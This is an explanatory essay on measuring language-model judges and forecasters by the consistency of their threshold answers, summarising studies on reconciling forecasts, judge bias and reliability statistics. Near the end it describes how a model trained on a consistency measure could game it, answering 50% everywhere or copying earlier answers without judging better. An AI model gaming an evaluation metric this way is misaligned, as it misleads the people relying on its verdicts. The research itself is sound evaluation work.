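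The choice of debate also matters, because a debate about "above 0.3" may leave out minor flaws that the judge needs to know about to rule on "above 0.9". An alternative is to run debates at several thresholds and show the judge all the transcripts before any verdict. This keeps the different arguments and lets the judge weigh them together, but the judge has much more to read. It also weakens the link between a debater's own arguments and the verdict, since a debater at 0.7 could lose over something raised at 0.9. Nobody appears to have tested either arrangement, but there is a close parallel in forecasting.

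### Reconciling forecasts by reading the reasons behind them

Yuan and colleagues at Bridgewater AIA Labs and MIT built a system that reads a model's contradictory forecasts and the reasoning for each. GPT-5.1 with web search made the forecasts. The questions came from ForecastBench, a regularly updated collection of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices.

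For each original question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones. The complement asks whether the event will fail to happen. A partition adds alternatives, exactly one of which must come true. A ladder adds events ordered so that each implies the next, such as winning by at least 5% and winning by at least 1%. A language model then checked the sets, and the researchers reviewed 50 approved sets of each kind by hand and found no mistakes. The test covered 1,587 original questions, averaging about seven questions per cluster. GPT-5.1 forecast every question separately and explained each forecast.

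A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, learned to reconcile the answers. It reads all the questions in a cluster, with their forecasts and explanations, and then revises the forecast for one of them at a time. Its training penalised three things in roughly equal measure: errors on original questions with known outcomes, contradictions, and large departures from GPT-5.1's forecasts. For a ladder with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, from the lowest rung to the highest, the penalty for contradictions is

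[max(0, p₂ − p₁) + … + max(0, pₖ − pₖ₋₁)]/(k − 1).

The penalty is the average rise per step, with falls counted as zero. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 rise by 0.1 on two of three steps, so their penalty is about 0.067. GPT-5.1's forecasts had an average penalty of 0.019, which the reconciler reduced to 0.003. Some violations remain because the reconciler still produces each probability separately.

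Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The reconciler lowered it from 0.152 to 0.138. These are the changes for the main methods, relative to GPT-5.1's single forecasts, with negative numbers meaning improvement:

| Method | Brier score | Ladder violations |
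|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −83% |
| Mean of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Projection onto the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation helped accuracy least. The reconciler's accuracy differs significantly from projection's (p = 0.001), but not from the ten-run mean's (p = 0.21). Its clear advantage over the ten-run mean is in consistency.

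The ten runs also show how much repetition can improve accuracy. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them removes nine tenths of the variance between runs and leaves the rest of the squared error unchanged. That variance must then make up about 7.3% of the original Brier score, so an unlimited number of runs would lower the score by only about 7.3%, and ten runs already achieve most of that reduction.

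The ladder violations that remain after averaging ten runs suggest that some contradictions recur from run to run. If all the contradictions came from independent, roughly normal errors, averaging would have shrunk the errors by a factor of √10 and reduced the size of the violations by at least 68%, but the actual reduction was 53%. GPT-5.1 may also have occasionally given a wildly wrong forecast, whose effect would be reduced but not eliminated by averaging ten runs.

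The 2.8% result for projection doesn't show how well isotonic repair of ladders works, because the projection enforced the complements and partitions at the same time. In addition, the Brier score covers only the original questions, whereas the guarantee for projection concerns the total error over all the questions it adjusts.

When GPT-5.1 reconciled the forecasts itself, it saw the questions, the numbers and the rules they had to satisfy, but not the explanations. This resembles asking a judge to fix conflicting answers without showing it the reasons it gave for them. In another test, GPT-5.1 also received the explanations and revised one forecast at a time. Accuracy improved by 5.8%, but ladder violations fell by only 2%. The two tests differ both in whether the model saw the explanations and in how firmly the prompt demanded consistency, so they don't isolate the effect of either. The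 closest match to showing a judge its contradiction would be to give an untrained model its own explanations and explicitly demand consistency, but Yuan and colleagues don't report that combination.

They did retrain the reconciler with one ingredient missing at a time:

| Version of the reconciler | Brier score | Ladder violations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −9.3% | −83% |
| Without the explanations | −2.7% | −79% |
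| Without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −37% |
| With ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −50% |

Only removing the explanations significantly reduced accuracy. Without them, the reconciler still removed most of the contradictions, but accuracy improved no more than it did with projection. Without the penalty, the reconciler was just as accurate but left more contradictions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that all three ingredients are needed to improve both accuracy and consistency, but their results provide no evidence that the related questions or the penalty improved accuracy. A reconciler that read ten explanations for the same question was about as accurate as one that read explanations for different rungs.

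The related questions may have had benefits that this score doesn't measure. GPT-5.1 was worse at forecasting complements (Brier score 0.176) than the original questions, although a consistent forecaster would score the same on both. The reconciler improved the score on complements by 20%, to 0.141, close to its score on the originals. Someone who needs good answers on every rung could gain more from reconciliation than the 9.3% suggests, but nobody can check this because most of the other rungs had no recorded outcomes.

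A questioner who grades plans has no outcomes on which to train a reconciler, and would need reference scores from experts instead. Averaging ten runs and asking GPT-5.1 to revise its forecasts with the explanations in view require no training. Both improved accuracy, though Yuan and colleagues did not test either gain for significance against the single forecasts. On this evidence, extra runs and the reasons behind the answers are worth the added compute. Projection and a bare instruction to be consistent are ways to get a ladder in order with less compute, but projection brought only a small gain in accuracy and the instruction made the forecasts worse.

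## What the frequency of violations says about a judge

A judge's violation rate mostly reflects its reliability, which is whether it would answer the same way again. A questioner usually cares more about accuracy, which is whether the answers are right. The rate is still a tempting grade for the judge because anyone can compute it without knowing the right answers, and for questions such as the quality of plans, there may be no right answers on record.

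A judge can give repeatable verdicts and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 language models judging paired answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95. Each pair appeared in both orders, so neither position should have won more than half the time, but one position won about 62% of Gemini's verdicts and 69% of Qwen's. All the judges ran at temperature 0, where a model tends to repeat its answers, including its mistakes.

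Accuracy also depends on the task. In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench, whose reference labels are people's preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. A single consistency score for Llama could not have predicted both ranks.

### From a violation rate to an error size

Under the noise model, a violation rate does translate into an error size. If the value lies midway between two rungs that are a distance d apart, and r is the violation rate on that pair, then

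s = −d / (2Φ⁻¹(√r)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a z-score. A rate of 9.5% on the pair 0.6/0.7 has a square root of 0.31 and a z-score of −0.5, so s is 0.1. A rate of 2.5% gives an s of 0.05.

The formula is valid only if a judge's errors are independent across the ladder. If the total error is 0.1 and half of its variance is shared across the ladder, the violation rate is 3.6%, from which the formula estimates an error of 0.057. If all of the error is shared, the formula gives an estimate of zero.

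Estimating a judge's error from the violation rate also requires knowing how far apart the judge takes the rungs to be, because the rate only determines the ratio of the error, s, to the spacing, d. A judge who takes 0.6 and 0.7 to be only 0.05 apart, because both seem to mean "fairly good", will violate the pair 9.5% of the time with an error of just 0.05.

Finally, the plans have to be where the formula assumes. A judge with an error of 0.1 violates the pair 0.6/0.7 on only 2.0% of plans if their values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, since most of the plans are nowhere near those two rungs. The formula would put this judge's error at 0.047, less than half its real size. The ordinal model offers a way around this, because the latent values cancel from the ratio of n₁ (plans with a yes at 0.6 and a no at 0.7) to n₂ (plans with the contradictory pair). Rearranging that result gives

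s ≈ 1.7d / ln(n₁/n₂).

With 55 plans in the right order and 10 in the wrong order, s is about 0.1. This version still assumes independent errors and known spacing. It estimates the scatter around the judge's own value, wherever that value lies.

### A wavering judge and a generous one

Suppose a plan is worth 0.65 and two judges answer the nine-rung ladder. The wavering judge has the right value in mind but makes an independent error of 0.05 on each rung. The generous judge makes no random errors but overrates every plan by 0.2.

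| | Wavering judge | Generous judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations on the pair 0.6/0.7 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Same nine answers when asked twice | 53% | 100% |
| Average count reading | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Typical error of the reading | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The generous judge ranks first by violation rate, despite an error four times as large. Asking every question twice gives the same ranking, because the generous judge makes exactly the same mistake both times.

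The generous judge gives nine yeses to every plan worth more than 0.7, so the best plans all tie. Below that, adding 0.2 to every plan's value doesn't change their order, so someone who only wants to rank plans might still prefer this judge.

How much of a real judge's error shows up as violations depends on where the error comes from. For the essay scores in Sunkavalli's study, variation between repeats made up about a fifth of the combined variance from repeats, severity and stable disagreements. If a judge's severity is the same on every rung, a violation rate would reflect that fifth and miss most of the rest.

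### Guttman's and Loevinger's coefficients

Social scientists faced a similar problem in the 1940s with questionnaires whose statements ran from mild to extreme. Someone who agrees with an extreme statement should also agree with the milder ones. Louis Guttman proposed a coefficient of reproducibility, which is one minus the share of answers that don't fit this pattern. A scale is usually considered good if its coefficient is at least 0.90.

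Here are a judge's answers on two rungs for 100 plans:

| | Yes to "above 0.7" | No to "above 0.7" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to "above 0.6" | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| No to "above 0.6" | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Five plans have a violation, and each needs only one changed answer to repair it. That makes 5 errors in 200 answers, so the coefficient is 0.975. This is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who flips coins would violate the pair on about 25 of the 100 plans and still get 0.875, just short of the standard.

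Jane Loevinger's coefficient, H, corrects for this by comparing the violations with the number that would occur by chance. The judge in the table says no at 0.6 for 45 plans and yes at 0.7 for 40. If the two answers had nothing to do with each other, the contradictory pair would turn up on 45 × 40/100 = 18 plans. Then

H = 1 − 5/18 = 0.72.

H is 1 if there are no violations and about 0 for a judge who answers by coin flip. It is undefined for a judge who says yes to everything, because the expected number of violations is zero. That is better than the perfect score Guttman's coefficient gives such a judge.

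But H depends on the plans as well as the judge. Take a judge with an independent error of 0.1. If the plans are spread evenly over the scale, its violation rate is 2%, compared with 18% expected by chance, so H is 0.89. If every plan is worth exactly 0.65, the answer at 0.6 doesn't help predict the answer at 0.7, so the violation rate matches the chance level and H is 0. The judge is no worse in the second case, but there are no differences between the plans for it to detect.

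Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found the same problem with KR-20, a related statistic that measures how strongly the yes-or-no items on a test go together. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the model got 4.72% of the checklist points wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so anyone who read it as the judge's reliability would have rated a perfect judge about the same. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

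Zhu also scattered errors at random over the correct verdicts, at the model's own error rates, and got an average KR-20 of 0.470. The model's real errors, which clustered within questions and answers, gave 0.522. These shared errors made the judge look more consistent, as they do on a ladder. Zhu objects for similar reasons to the 0.7 cutoff that Choi and colleagues set for marginal reliability, since a capable judge could fall below it if the texts were all about equally good.

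### More violations than noise predicts

A single contradictory ladder could come from random error or from something systematic, such as anchoring. Repeating the questions can help distinguish the two. Suppose a questioner asks about one plan 200 times on each of two rungs, always in a fresh conversation, and the judge says yes 70% of the time at 0.6 and 30% at 0.7. If the errors are independent, the judge should say no to "above 0.6" and yes to "above 0.7" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of ladders.

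The questioner then runs 100 ladders, each in a single conversation with the rungs shuffled. If random error is the same size as in the separate conversations, about nine ladders should contain contradictory answers to the pair, give or take three. If 21 do, random error of that size is not enough to explain them. The likely cause is the earlier numbers or answers, which the judge can now see, and the questioner can test this by fixing the order. If only two ladders do, the judge is probably relying on one impression, or repeating one error, throughout the conversation, so the low rate doesn't show that the judge is more accurate.

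This comparison misses a habit that affects only one rung. If the judge says yes 30% of the time at 0.6 and 70% of the time at 0.7, the predicted share of ladders with the violation is 49%. The real share may match that exactly, even though the response curve rises where it shouldn't. To test for such a rise, the questioner can apply isotonic repair to the shares of yeses, simulate many sets of answers from the repaired curve, and count how often the simulated shares need as much repair as the real ones. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the wording is the first thing to check.

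Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran a test of this kind on stated payments. They gave six language models a short description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In one type of question, the models stated the most the person would pay for an item. In the other, they saw two offers with prices and stated how much the second price would have to change for the person to have no preference between them.

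Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay $300 for one flight and $380 for another, and both cost $250. The second flight's price would have to rise by $80 to make the offers equally attractive. If the model puts this increase at $50, no pair of values fits all three answers. The best compromise is $310 and $370, which misses each answer by $10.

Ford and colleagues found the best compromise for each whole set of questions and measured how far the model's answers typically were from it. They asked the model each question 15 times and resampled the answers to find how large a gap random variation alone could produce. They tested nine sets per model, one for each combination of three domains and three descriptions. The gap was larger than random variation could explain in all nine sets for five of the six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and in four sets for Qwen 3.6 27B.

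The typical miss was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels, though the question sets differed too much to compare the domains fairly. Asking more often would not have helped, because these misses are disagreements between averages.

Much of the trouble came from mixing the two types of question. Answers to the two types differed significantly in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 13%. The discrepancies were generally smaller when Ford and colleagues used only price changes and compared a direct step from one offer to another with the sum of smaller steps. A ladder is closer to this second test because all its rungs use the same type of question. A judge could therefore answer a ladder without violations and still give a quite different number when asked for the value directly.

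The study used one wording for each type of question and no human answers, so it can't show which type comes closer to what a person would really pay, or whether people would be more consistent.

### Orderly answers around an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed that people's valuations can be orderly even when something irrelevant has set their level. They asked 55 business students about six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, in effect a threshold question. Then they named the most they would pay. Each student had a chance of buying one of the products on these terms, so the answers had real consequences.

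Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The correlation between the digits and the offers ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, depending on the product. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They seemed to know which product they valued more, but not how much they valued either one.

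Each student heard the same number for all six products, which would push all of that student's offers in the same direction and leave their order intact. Similarly, a judge who hears one number before the ladder starts, such as another grader's score, could give answers that are consistent with each other but put the threshold in the wrong place.

In a second experiment, 132 people at MIT set prices for listening to an unpleasant noise. Everyone heard a sample first, so they knew what they were pricing. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The first group later demanded an average of 40 cents, and the second 60 cents. A third group, who had heard no number, asked for 44 cents.

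After each stated price, the computer asked whether the participant would accept 5 cents less and 5 cents more, which amounts to one rung on each side of the switch point. If the answers didn't fit the price, it pointed this out and asked the participant to reconsider. The computer pushed people to be consistent to within a few cents, but the anchor had moved their prices by 20 cents.

Ariely and colleagues think the first decision sets a precedent. Someone who agrees to pay $25 for an ordinary wine will also pay $25 for a better one, and all their later answers will be consistent with the first, even if the first was nearly arbitrary. On this account, consistency shows that people remember their earlier answers, and the same could be true of a language model that answers a whole ladder in one conversation.

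### Are consistent judges more accurate?

Consistency and accuracy might still go together in practice, because a careless or weak judge may well be both inconsistent and inaccurate. The violation rate would then be a useful warning, even though it doesn't measure bias.

Paleka and colleagues tested this with forecasts, which can eventually be checked against what happened. They used eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and left out forecasters that did worse than always saying 50%. For each of ten rules, most forecasters answered 200 sets of related questions from forecasting platforms and 300 from news articles. The answers within each set had to satisfy the rule. Because of the cost, o1-preview answered only 50 sets per rule in total.

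The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's violations, measured by guaranteed betting profit, and its Brier score. A positive number means forecasters with more violations tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
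| P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The third row is the rule for a ladder, with A as the higher rung and B as the lower one. Its correlations are positive but modest. If there were 16 forecasters, a correlation of 0.51 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.80, and pairs of forecasters that share a model are not really independent. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, predicted accuracy slightly better than the ladder rule did on both sets of questions, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score.

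Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more consistent. The rule with the strongest correlation involves conditional probabilities, which a forecaster can hardly get right without working out how the events are connected. The ladder rule is easier to satisfy. In 27% of the platform pairs and 18% of the news pairs, o1-mini still broke it at least as badly as a forecaster who gives the lower rung 50% and the higher rung 60%.

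Caspar Oesterheld looked for the same relationship between accuracy and inconsistency in a field without agreed answers, in a small experiment that a colleague cross-posted to the forum LessWrong. Language models rated critiques of arguments on philosophical and other conceptual questions, and Oesterheld added 398 lightly reworded critiques. Oesterheld measured accuracy by how well a model's ranking of the critiques matched the ranking from reference ratings. Inconsistency was the squared difference between a model's average ratings of two equivalent critiques, minus the part expected from random variation between repeats. Oesterheld divided this by the variance of all the model's ratings, so that a model could not look consistent by giving every critique nearly the same rating.

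Across 32 models, the correlation between error and inconsistency was 0.38 (p = 0.03). This excludes one Qwen model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19 (p = 0.30), although the rank correlation barely changes, from 0.36 to 0.35. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variance, and there were clear exceptions, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap model that was among the most consistent.

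Coherence has helped in combining human forecasts. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked forecasters extra questions with logically related answers. They adjusted each person's forecasts to make them coherent and gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. In two studies this improved on a simple average by up to 30%, though part of that gain came from the adjustment rather than the weights.

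Weighting judges of plans this way would help if the judges differed mainly in noise. But if they differed mainly in severity, the generous judge from the earlier example would get more weight than the wavering one, and the combined value would be worse than a plain average.

### Choosing and training judges for consistency

Even if judges with fewer violations tend to be more accurate, choosing the judges with the fewest violations may select inaccurate ones. Suppose that 95 of 100 judges differ only in how noisy they are, so that those with fewer violations are more accurate. The other five ignore the plans and always answer yes for thresholds up to 0.5 and no for those above. Consistency might still predict accuracy reasonably well over the whole group. But these five judges have no violations at all, so anyone who picks the most consistent judges will pick them first.

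Oesterheld tried a mild form of selection by varying the prompt and temperature while keeping the model fixed. Across 116 combinations for GPT-5 Nano, inconsistency and error had a correlation of 0.24. If both were normally distributed, choosing the most consistent of the 116 would give a judge about 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than average, compared with about 2.6 for choosing by accuracy directly. Across 105 combinations for Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was only 0.03, so choosing by consistency would have improved accuracy by almost nothing.

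Enforcing consistency directly has done no better. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions, replaces the answers with consistent ones and repeats this up to four times. It became more consistent on the rules it was correcting for, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. The researchers tried only a few versions because of the cost. Likewise, the reconciler that Yuan and colleagues trained was just as accurate without its penalty for contradictions.

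Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a measure could learn to satisfy it without forecasting any better. Answering 50% to every question satisfies several of their rules, including the one for ladders. A judge of plans could likewise satisfy the measure without judging any better, by using the same switch point for every plan or by copying its earlier answers.

Instructions alone can push a judge some way in this direction. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) test what verdicts language-model judges give when there is no difference to detect. (Dark current is the signal that a light sensor gives in the dark.) They showed judges pairs of identical answers, where the only sensible verdict is a tie, and pairs with a better and a worse answer to the same task. Qwen2.5-32B called all 102 identical pairs a tie under both neutral and strict instructions.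 On the unequal pairs, it chose the better answer 82% of the time with the neutral instructions and 59% with the strict ones. The strict instructions raised the number of ties on these pairs from 1 to 67 in 204 verdicts, so the judge made fewer wrong choices but also missed many real differences.

By contrast, gpt-oss-120b under neutral instructions failed the test with identical answers by preferring one of the two in 2 of 102 cases, but it chose the better answer 89% of the time. Someone who selected judges only by that test would keep the strict Qwen2.5 and reject gpt-oss-120b.

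A perfect score on 102 cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 2.9%. The wavering judge violates the pair 0.6/0.7 on 2.5% of ladders, so about 7% of samples of 102 ladders would show no violation.

The questioner has to change the plans to catch a judge that is consistent because it ignores them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter and how often it changes after one that should. They proved that neither rate limits the other. For example, a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

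The experiment used scientific claims that might go beyond the evidence. For example, an edit could widen a claim from one river basin to all basins, or add that a method works "substantially and consistently". Human annotators decided which edits made a claim worse. At settings where seven language models kept their verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits, they kept it after 94.5% of those edits on average, but noticed only 31.9% of the harmful ones. They noticed edits that widened a claim about 12 percentage points more often than edits that made it more emphatic.

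The same test would work on a ladder, without reference scores. The questioner removes a safeguard that everyone agrees the plan needs, asks all nine rungs again, and checks whether the switch point falls. The generous judge would pass, because its value, though 0.2 too high, would still fall with the plan's quality. The test can therefore detect indifference, but detecting bias requires comparison with reference scores.
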